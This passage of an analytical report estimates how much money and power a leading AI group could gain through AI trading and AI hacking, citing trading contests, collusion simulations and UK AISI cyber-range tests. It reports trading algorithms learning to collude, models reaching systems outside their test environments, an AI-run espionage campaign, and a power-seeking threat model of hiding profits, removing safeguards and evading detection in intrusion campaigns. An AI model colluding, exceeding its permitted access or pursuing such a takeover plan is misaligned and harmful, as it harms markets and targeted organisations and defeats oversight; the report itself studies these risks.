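| $140.6 million | $703,000 | $703,000 | $0 |
| $250 million | $1,250,000 | $1,667,000 | −$417,000 |

The AI should keep buying until the price has risen by the full 0.5 per cent, because beyond that point each extra share costs more than it is worth. The most profitable trade size is V(E/Yσ)², or $62.5 million. Market impact reduces the gain by two thirds, to about $104,000.

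The largest possible profit is VE³/(3Y²σ²). Because the edge, *E*, is cubed, doubling it to 1 per cent multiplies the profit by eight, to about $833,000 on a trade of $250 million. A lower *Y* also raises the profit. At the original edge of 0.5 per cent, the AI would earn about $147,000 with the Tokyo average of 0.84. It would earn about $900,000 with Vasaikar's corrected figure of 0.34, but would have to buy more than half of everything sold that day.

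This assumes that the price soon reaches its fair value and that the AI can then sell without pushing the price back down. If selling cost as much as buying, the best trade would be a quarter of the size and earn a quarter of the profit.

### From one share to whole markets

For a given edge and volatility, profit is proportional to trading volume. A thousand companies like the one in the example would have a combined volume of $1 trillion a day, which is the same order of magnitude as the world's stock markets. If the AI had a new edge of 0.5 per cent in every share every day, it would earn $104 million a day, or $26 billion in a year of 250 trading days.

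Currencies and bonds trade in larger amounts, but their prices move less. Markets Media reports that Tradeweb, an electronic marketplace mainly for bonds and interest-rate derivatives, handled more than $2.6 trillion a day in 2025. The table uses that figure and round assumptions for the other volumes and for volatility. It keeps the edge at a fixed fraction of volatility, because a trader cannot expect to make 0.5 per cent a day from a price that rarely moves that much.

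| Market | Traded per day | Daily volatility | Yearly profit if edge is ¼ of volatility | Yearly profit if edge is ½ of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $1 trillion | 2% | $26 billion | $208 billion |
| Currencies | $3 trillion | 0.5% | $20 billion | $156 billion |
| Bonds and interest-rate derivatives | $2.6 trillion | 0.4% | $14 billion | $108 billion |
| All three | $6.6 trillion | | about $60 billion | about $470 billion |

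Some of the inputs are clearly wrong, though the errors push the estimate in different directions. Tradeweb's total includes short-term loans whose prices hardly move, but it leaves out everything that trades elsewhere. The assumptions about skill are generous. If price changes follow a bell curve, an edge of a quarter of daily volatility means predicting the direction of every asset, every day, and being right about 60 per cent of the time. An edge of half the daily volatility raises that to about 70 per cent.

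The larger total also requires the AI to account for a quarter of everything traded each day. Other traders would notice and change how they traded. A paper from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that very fast AI may even make markets less predictable, because predictions change the prices being predicted. So $60 billion a year from short-term trading looks high but imaginable, while $470 billion would require other traders to keep losing without reacting.

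### The best human records

The most successful fund on record is Medallion, which the mathematician Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, runs for its own staff. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Medallion earned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. One of the firm's executives said the fund was right on only 50.75 per cent of its trades, but it made money by placing an enormous number of these slightly favourable bets.

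Renaissance has kept Medallion to roughly $10 billion by paying out its profits. If the fund had reinvested everything and kept earning 66 per cent a year, $10 billion would have become $1.6 trillion in ten years. The people who knew its strategies best evidently didn't expect them to work at that size. The square-root law explains why, since making every trade four times as large quadruples the gains before impact but multiplies the cost of impact by eight.

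Trading firms now earn more than Medallion did. Jane Street, which specialises in buying from and selling to other investors, took in $39.6 billion in 2025 with 3,500 employees. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) notes that this was 11 per cent more than JPMorgan's trading revenue, and that rising values of Jane Street's stakes in private companies lifted its profits. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record 40bn trading haul* gives $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities. These figures are revenue, and profits are lower. Citadel Securities earned about $6.5 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026).

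Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports that all non-bank trading firms together took in $114 billion in 2025, up 45 per cent in a year. A group that captured all of it would have about a sixth of Walmart's revenue. The group could also take money from banks and hedge funds, which the $114 billion excludes. But much of the total is payment for standing ready to trade at any moment, and an AI would have to provide that service to earn it.

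These firms also offer some evidence about whether a company could trade in secret. Jane Street is private and treats its results as confidential, yet people who knew the results told reporters within four months of the end of the year. Medallion kept its methods secret for decades, although its huge profits were widely known. An AI company could probably hide its methods for longer than its profits, but once people knew about the profits, they could easily guess where they came from.

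### Longer bets, borrowed money and private knowledge

A trader with good long-term forecasts could earn much more. Suppose the AI predicts shares 100 days ahead and its edge is still a quarter of the volatility over that period. Volatility grows with the square root of time, so the edge is 5 per cent. By the same formula, the best positions would earn $260 billion a year from shares alone, ten times as much as daily trading.

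But those positions would add up to more than $6 trillion. With $100 billion of its own, the group would earn about $11 billion a year. Market impact is the main limit on short-term trades, while the trader's own capital is the main limit on long-term ones. The assumption about skill is also harder to accept for long-term trades, since an AI that can predict tomorrow's orders may not be good at predicting company profits months ahead.

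Traders who lack capital can borrow it, but borrowing also magnifies their losses. Someone who invests $1 of their own money and $2 of borrowed money loses 60 per cent of their own money if prices fall by 20 per cent. Lenders usually demand more cash or force a sale well before the borrower's money runs out, so a temporary fall in prices can ruin a trader whose forecast eventually proves correct.

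This happened recently to Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who knew a good deal about AI. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, on the theory that AI would need far more chips, memory and electricity. In July 2026 the fund had $24 billion. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the fund's AI infrastructure shares fell that month while the software companies it had bet against rose. Lenders wanted cash. The fund sold most of its stock portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, according to Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, and the shares rose when the news came out. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*,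 though Aschenbrenner's theory may still prove correct.

Hall draws a similar lesson from Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. The fund nearly collapsed after Russia's financial crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. A superhuman trader would presumably understand the risk of heavy borrowing and borrow less, but it would also earn less.

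An AI company also knows what it is about to release, which gives it an advantage even without skill at forecasting markets. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent as investors worried about DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model. Someone who had borrowed and sold $5 billion of Nvidia shares just beforehand, then bought them back after the fall, could have made about $800 million. This estimate allows for the effect of the trades on the price, assuming a daily volume of $30 billion and a volatility of 3 per cent. But the timing was hard to predict, because DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier and the market barely reacted for several days.

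The law restricts only some such trades. American insider-trading law mainly applies to people who misuse information they have a duty to keep confidential. An engineer who bets on an employer's launch plans breaks that duty. The company owns the plans, so it has more freedom to use them to trade other companies' shares, though not its own. It would be in legal trouble if it traded on secrets a customer or supplier had shared in confidence. The European Union's rules are broader and would probably cover more of these trades.

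A company can also release market-moving news itself. It might have its AI search other companies' published accounts for signs of fraud, bet against the worst offender, and then publish the evidence. Some hedge funds already do this with human researchers. Publishing the evidence means the company doesn't have to wait for other investors to notice the fraud, but it can use each discovery only once, and a false accusation would be market manipulation.

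### What the money could buy

If the leading group does earn $60 billion a year, compute is probably the purchase that would help it most. The money would pay for 125 training runs at the $480 million that Grok-4 cost, and better AI might then earn still more. But the largest technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and they compete for chips from the same few factories. The group could join them with $60 billion, but it could not outbid them all. Its main advantage over a company that raises money from investors would be that it did not have to answer to anyone.

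Money may also become easier to turn into results. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that rich people often struggle to buy talent, because it is scarce and hard to recognise, and the most talented people tend to care less about money. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would remove these obstacles if it replaced workers. A fortune made just before such AI arrived could then buy far more power than the same fortune buys today.

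Political spending is small compared with the sums in markets. Companies and interest groups together spend a little over $4 billion a year lobbying the American federal government, and the 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion. The group could outspend everyone else combined on both. But money buys advertisements more easily than votes. The billionaire Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa.

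Buying companies is slower and more public than trading. Anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed American company with the aim of influencing it must disclose the stake within five business days, and the share price usually jumps. Competition authorities can block a takeover. Where a founder's shares carry extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg's do at Meta, an outsider could buy most of the stock and still be outvoted. Investment managers with more than $100 million in American shares must publish their holdings every quarter, which would make it harder to keep a trading operation secret.

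Exchanges and regulators can also limit how much one trader can hold, or change the rules when someone holds too much. In 1979 the brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt bought a large part of the world's privately held silver, much of it with borrowed money, and the price rose from $6 an ounce to about $50. In January 1980 the exchanges restricted new purchases. By late March silver was below $11, and the Hunts could not pay their lenders.

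A state can seize the money a trader makes. Shares and bank balances are entries in records that other people keep, and those people obey courts and governments. In July 2025 India's market regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from trading and impounded about $570 million that it called unlawful gains, although the firm denied manipulating prices. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia could not force them to return it despite having nuclear weapons.

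A government that controlled the best AI could exempt its own traders from these rules at home, and its courts would not seize the profits. But it would also have the least need for the money. The American federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year in revenue, so another $60 billion would add about 1 per cent.

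## How well AI trades in practice

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried to build an AI trader and gave up. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in London, and they planned a project called DeepTick. DeepMind later decided to work alone and had more than 20 researchers and engineers on the project. Former employees give two explanations for why it ended. One is that markets proved too complex, although the AI sometimes outperformed them in simulations. The other is that Hassabis was more interested in other problems.

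In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, after practising against itself millions of times. A computer can simulate Go perfectly because the rules never change, but nobody can simulate next year's stock market. A trading AI therefore has only one history to learn from, and other traders are learning from the same history. The failure of a ten-year-old project is weak evidence about current AI, but it shows that superhuman skill at a hard game need not carry over to trading.

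### Contests with real money

Several startups now let language models trade real money in public. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the American company Nof1, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days in the autumn of 2025. They could take positions worth up to 20 times their own money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22 per cent and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5 per cent. The other four lost between 31 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 63 per cent (GPT-5). The models received only market data, not news. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, conceded that language models handle series of numbers badly.

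In the next season, eight models traded contracts that track the prices of American technology shares, each under four sets of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 35 per cent from 158 trades. Under the same set of rules, Qwen made 1,418 trades, though it had won the first season with only 43.

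AI models also did poorly when betting on events. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to bet on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16 and 31 per cent. The same models lost only 1.1 per cent on average on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for bets themselves but had less time. Models that did more research did not get better results.

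*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public record of AI trading. Customers funded 3,505 accounts with their own money, which copies of one Qwen model used to trade obscure cryptocurrencies for 21 days. Only 16 per cent of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Fees explain some of the losses. Each trade cost 2.3 per cent, so an account traded in full 30 times would lose half its value to fees alone.

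A later group of agents from the same company traded mostly with pretend money, at much lower fees, and still lost. They usually borrowed enough to take positions five times the size of their stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. Barton and colleagues also gave 416 recorded situations to three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. These short-term cryptocurrency trades may have offered no opportunities for a better model to find.

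HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a six-week contest in live currency trading. Kimi K2.5 earned the highest return and managed its risks more carefully than most competitors. The school warns that six weeks is only a snapshot.

### Luck, memory and tomorrow's news

If enough AI models enter a trading contest, at least one will usually make a profit by luck. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests. At least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. If six models each have an independent 30 per cent chance of making a profit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶).

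A backtest, which replays past markets to see how a strategy would have done, can cover many years at little cost, but a language model may remember what happened. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer would have scored 53 per cent. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes an earlier study in which even the best agents lost half or more of their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended.

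A backtest can also give the AI information too early if the news is misdated. Many companies publish their results just after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. If the tester records only the date and lets the AI trade at that day's closing price, the AI can trade on the results before they are published. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells after bad. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade with the dating mistake and lost 0.07 per cent with the correct times.

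Wang then tested six small and mid-sized models with correct news times, sometimes also hiding company names and dates. The models chose among 56 large American companies about once a week, in the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. Wang subtracted from each result what the agent would have earned just from its general exposures, such as owning shares while the market rose. The remainder, called alpha, might reflect skill at picking shares.

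None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 per cent a year. Random shares from the same industries did about as well as the ones the agents chose. The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly, holding 69 per cent of their money in shares at the peak and 14 per cent at the bottom. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports similar results for Chinese shares, where one model had an alpha near zero and the others did worse.

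These tests could easily miss a modest skill. A year-long run measures alpha with a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent with a true alpha of 3 points a year would need about 23 years to be two standard errors above zero. But a return like Medallion's 66 per cent a year would be obvious almost immediately. Wang's agents were clearly not superhuman traders, but they weren't the most capable models either, and nobody outside the leading companies can test their unreleased models.

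### What the professionals do

Public contests also leave out most of what a trading firm would give an AI. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says the models have never seen the methods secretive firms use. He also expects people whose AI traders begin to work to keep quiet about it. If so, the public record would keep showing losses for some time after a company had succeeded.

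Large funds use AI widely but do not give it control of their money. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* describes growing use in research and operations. Hall said in 2024 that some firms used neural networks to look for new trading signals, then traded on them with simpler programs whose behaviour they could predict. An AI could therefore add a lot to a firm's profits without placing any orders, and outsiders would have trouble telling how much it had added.

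A few funds have let AI choose their investments. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to pick American shares, fell far behind the S&P 500 over its first several years. Watson was much weaker than today's language models, so the fund's returns are little evidence of how well those models would trade. The fund mostly shows that investors had already been promised gains from AI.

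### Why AI traders crowd each other out

The losses in these contests might come from poor training or from something more permanent about markets. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, built a mathematical model to find out when AI can beat human traders. People trade one asset again and again. Its true value, *v*, is different each time, and nobody knows it in advance. A trader who buys *x* units at price *p* earns

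π = (v − p)x − (γ/2)x²

The last term is a cost that grows with the size of the trade, and *γ* sets how quickly it grows. Four groups take part:

- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Naive humans each receive a private clue about the value but ignore what the price reveals about other people's clues.
- Sophisticated humans use both their clue and the price, and anticipate how others will trade.
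- AI traders receive no clues and learn only from prices and their own profits.

The AI traders use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. Each has a menu of rules of the form "buy *μ* units, minus *β* for every dollar of price", and keeps a score for each rule. After using a rule, it updates the score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (latest profit + ρ × best current score)

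Here *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts, and *ρ* sets how much future profits count. If *α* is 0.1 and we ignore future profits, a rule with a score of 10 that then earns 20 moves up to 11. The AI usually picks high-scoring rules but sometimes tries others, in case their low scores were due to bad luck.

The AI traders start with different rules and settings. But they use the same prices and have the same objective, so under fairly general conditions they all end up with the same rule, which is the best one based on price alone. Dou and colleagues call this algorithmic herding. They prove that each AI's profit shrinks towards zero as more of them trade.

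A simpler example shows why. Suppose a share trading at $100 is worth $105, and each million shares that AI traders buy raises the price by $1. Everyone pays the final price, and each trader buys the amount that earns it the most, given what the others buy.

| Separate AI traders | Shares bought in total | Final price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | $102.50 | $6.25 million |
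| 2 | 3.33 million | $103.33 | $5.56 million |
| 9 | 4.5 million | $104.50 | $2.25 million |
| 99 | 4.95 million | $104.95 | $0.25 million |

A trader acting alone stops at 2.5 million shares because buying more would raise the price it pays for all its shares. With 99 traders, most of that extra cost falls on the other traders, so together they buy until almost no profit is left.

### When the AI wins in the model

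In the model, fully rational humans always earn more than the AI traders, because they know everything the price reveals and have a clue of their own. They also trade less aggressively than they otherwise would, which gives the AI less to learn from. Naive humans also earn more than the AI if there is enough random trading, because the price is then so noisy that a private clue is a better guide to the asset's value.

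The AI traders are guaranteed a chance of beating naive humans only when random trading is low. In the paper's main example, 30 per cent of traders are naive humans, 30 per cent are sophisticated humans and 40 per cent are AI. Both *γ* and the volatility of the asset's value are set to 1. Naive humans are then sure to win if the volatility of random trading is above 0.3. If it is below 0.15, the AI wins when the humans' clues are of middling quality. Very good clues let the humans win directly, while very bad ones put too little information into the price for the AI to learn anything.

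The leading group might have private information and be large enough to move prices, but Dou and colleagues deliberately gave their AI traders neither advantage. A language model can read company accounts, court records and shipping data, and work out what they imply. If its conclusions were as good as the best human's clue, and it also learned from prices, it would be in the position of the fully rational human, who always beats those who see only prices. The theorem is about who has information and doesn't require the best-informed trader to be human.

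Getting that information is harder than reading the news. When Wang took the headlines away from two of the models, their returns hardly changed, presumably because prices already reflected the news in them. An AI would have to find something other traders had missed, such as a false entry in a supplier's accounts. There is a little evidence that models can analyse companies usefully. Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models, found that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in late 2025. But that rate may not be impressive if most estimates moved the same way, and a correct forecast earns nothing if the price already reflects it.

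### Algorithms that learn to collude

Separate AI traders might also avoid crowding each other out by learning not to compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated AI traders that did have private information. The traders learned not to compete even though they could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices were not very efficient, the AIs learned to punish each other. Each traded cautiously until the price moved in a way that suggested one of them had traded aggressively. Then they all traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to be the first to do so.

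The other way needs no strategy. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8. If an AI tries aggressive trading and gets a lucky result of 16, it will keep trading aggressively, and its estimate of what aggressive trading earns will gradually fall to 10. If the first result is an unlucky 4, the AI switches to cautious trading and may never learn that aggressive trading earns more. When several AIs learn like this, bad luck makes all of them too cautious, which raises everyone's profits. This happens under a wider range of conditions than punishment does.

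American competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, so it would be hard to apply to algorithms that collude without one. This kind of collusion would let the leading group keep profiting after rivals caught up, but the group would have to share the profits with them. A better AI might earn more by detecting that rivals were trading cautiously and trading aggressively against them, at least until they adapted.

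### One owner with many agents

A single owner can tell its agents to cooperate instead of relying on them to discover cooperation by accident. It can have all 99 traders in the table buy 2.5 million shares between them, and keep the whole $6.25 million. American law generally does not treat a company's coordination with itself as a conspiracy, though the rules against market manipulation still apply. So although crowding looks bad for AI traders in general, an owner whose AI nobody else had would have an advantage.

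The owner's agents would still vary less in their opinions than their number suggests. In the cryptocurrency experiment that Barton and colleagues describe, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The accounts belonged to different customers and had different instructions, but the same model ran them all.

Copies that make the same mistakes cannot correct each other. If *N* forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is *c*, the variance of their average is

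σ²(c + (1 − c)/N)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten thousand copies are only about as accurate as two independent forecasters. An owner could give the copies different data or train several different models, but both take money and time. On a larger scale, Hall worries that if most traders came to rely on similar AI, they might all sell at once and turn a small shock into a crash. A dominant owner could lose heavily in such a crash if its agents had all bought the same assets.

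No public experiment has tested an AI that trades on the scale of a dominant owner. The agents in *Prediction Arena* and Alpha Arena had $10,000 each, too little to move most prices. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) comes closer because its simulated agents learn how their own orders affect the price, but each agent trades only one of ten American stocks. In theory, a lone owner could stop its agents from competing with each other and wasting its advantage. But it would first need information that prices do not already reflect, and the language models in public tests have not shown that they can reliably find it.

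## What automated hacking can do

AI is much better at breaking into computers than at beating markets. One reason is that a model can practise hacking, much as AlphaGo practised Go. A developer can copy a program, let a model attack the copy thousands of times, and see at once which attempts worked. A flaw in a program also remains until someone fixes it, while a bargain in the market disappears as people buy it.

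A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what its owner meant to forbid. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of one, and an intrusion is unauthorised entry. Software makers fix vulnerabilities by releasing patches, which customers then have to install. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

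Finding a flaw, using it and staying inside unnoticed are separate skills. In March 2017 the makers of a popular tool for building websites announced a flaw in it and released a patch. The American credit-reporting company Equifax failed to install the patch, and in May intruders used the flaw to get in. They stayed for 76 days before anyone noticed, and took data on about 147 million people. They could read about the flaw online instead of discovering it themselves, but they had to stay hidden long enough to find and copy the data.

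### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on AI hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover from failures without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, helped review the design.

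Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy's research systems in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, having lost a twelfth to an unrelated fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Given its 12 successes, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent.

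AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to do original research. They formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five months AISI spent building the range don't show how long human hackers would have taken to complete it, though some news reports contrasted them with the five-hour run.

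Progress during 2026 was fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts and an average of 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, according to AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement because no model had done it before.

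AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

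Success in a simulated network might not carry over to real products, so Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on its tests, gave models current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, in part of a common browser and in an up-to-date phone. Irregular had switched off one layer of protection, so the browser flaw would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser.

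Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category. Astra, the newer model, was much better than Sol at breaking into systems. On separate tasks that tested whether a model could evade detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent.

### Missing defenders and small budgets

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company. It ran automatic security software but had no staff watching to cut off intruders. A set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first. AISI had also turned off one standard protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. These gaps may explain why GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

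The test had no human defenders, so it couldn't show whether a model could keep its access or do damage on a live network. AISI's April tests had the same weakness and didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is also small, with no cloud services or real users. Its size could make it easier to attack than a real network, because a model has less to search, or harder, because there are fewer ways in.

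AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, so customers using the public versions would find hacking harder. But the results are just as relevant to the leading group, since a developer can remove the safeguards from its own models.

In other ways the tests understate what AI can do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better software around the model or skilled human guidance could improve them. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with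 more time, and companies may have unreleased models that are better than any AISI has tested.

### Thousands of cheap attempts

An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a successful intrusion is *c*/*p*. To illustrate with invented success rates, suppose a team of human hackers costs $1 million a year and makes 50 serious attempts, of which 40 per cent succeed. Suppose AI agents cost $200 per attempt, a little more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, but succeed only 2 per cent of the time because real targets have defenders. Each successful intrusion would cost $50,000 on average with the human team and $10,000 with the AI agents.

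| | Human team | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $20,000 | $200 |
| Attempts for $1 million | 50 | 5,000 |
| Success rate | 40% | 2% |
| Successful intrusions | 20 | 100 |
| Cost per intrusion | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Even if the agents succeeded only once in 250 attempts, they would cost no more per intrusion than the humans. They could also finish much sooner. At 15.4 hours each, 5,000 attempts would take one agent almost nine years, but a thousand agents could finish in just over three days.

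Weaker models can be far cheaper. The technology news site The Decoder reports that one long attempt on AISI's earlier ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19 per attempt, an attacker who succeeded once in about 42,000 attempts would match the human team's cost per intrusion. A criminal might still profit from a model that can break into only the most careless organisations.

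A group seeking power over others probably cares more about particular targets, such as a defence ministry, and repeated attempts help less against these. If each attempt on one target had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose instead that the model can never break into 80 per cent of targets and has a 10 per cent chance per attempt against the rest. The average success rate is still 2 per cent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target would have only about a 20 per cent chance of at least one success.

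Large campaigns are also hard to hide. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of being detected, a campaign of 100 attempts would escape detection 37 per cent of the time, while one of 5,000 would almost certainly be detected. A thief may not mind being detected after taking the money. A spy who wants to read a government's messages for years would do better with a few careful attempts, but the tests show less improvement in the skills this requires.

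### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. In September it had discovered hackers using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They broke into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the humans had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily verify its estimate.

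Anthropic was able to detect the campaign and ban the hackers' accounts because they were using a model on its servers. It could not have done this if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. An outside company would also not be able to detect the leading group using its own model for a similar campaign.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. The AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools. But they were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and they exploited only known weaknesses. Ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

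One of these attacks hit the European Commission, which noticed it on 22 October. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that it reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than 10 days. The Commission had taken some services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, describes the attackers as unknown. An attack can evidently cause a lot of inconvenience without giving the attackers much they can use.

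A startup called Cathedral showed in October that its AI agents could break into the business systems of Anthropic, a leading AI company (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). Cathedral's researchers said the agents got in through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model parameters, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

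The agents got in quickly but did not reach the parameters, the files a rival would most want to steal. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's better-protected systems would have stopped them, since a research team has reasons to end an attack that a thief doesn't.

Models have also broken into real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. They mostly used basic methods, such as exposed passwords.

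### Mythos and Project Glasswing

The same skill at finding flaws can help defenders fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public. It gave selected organisations access through a new programme, Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything as good. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws in their own code within about two months.

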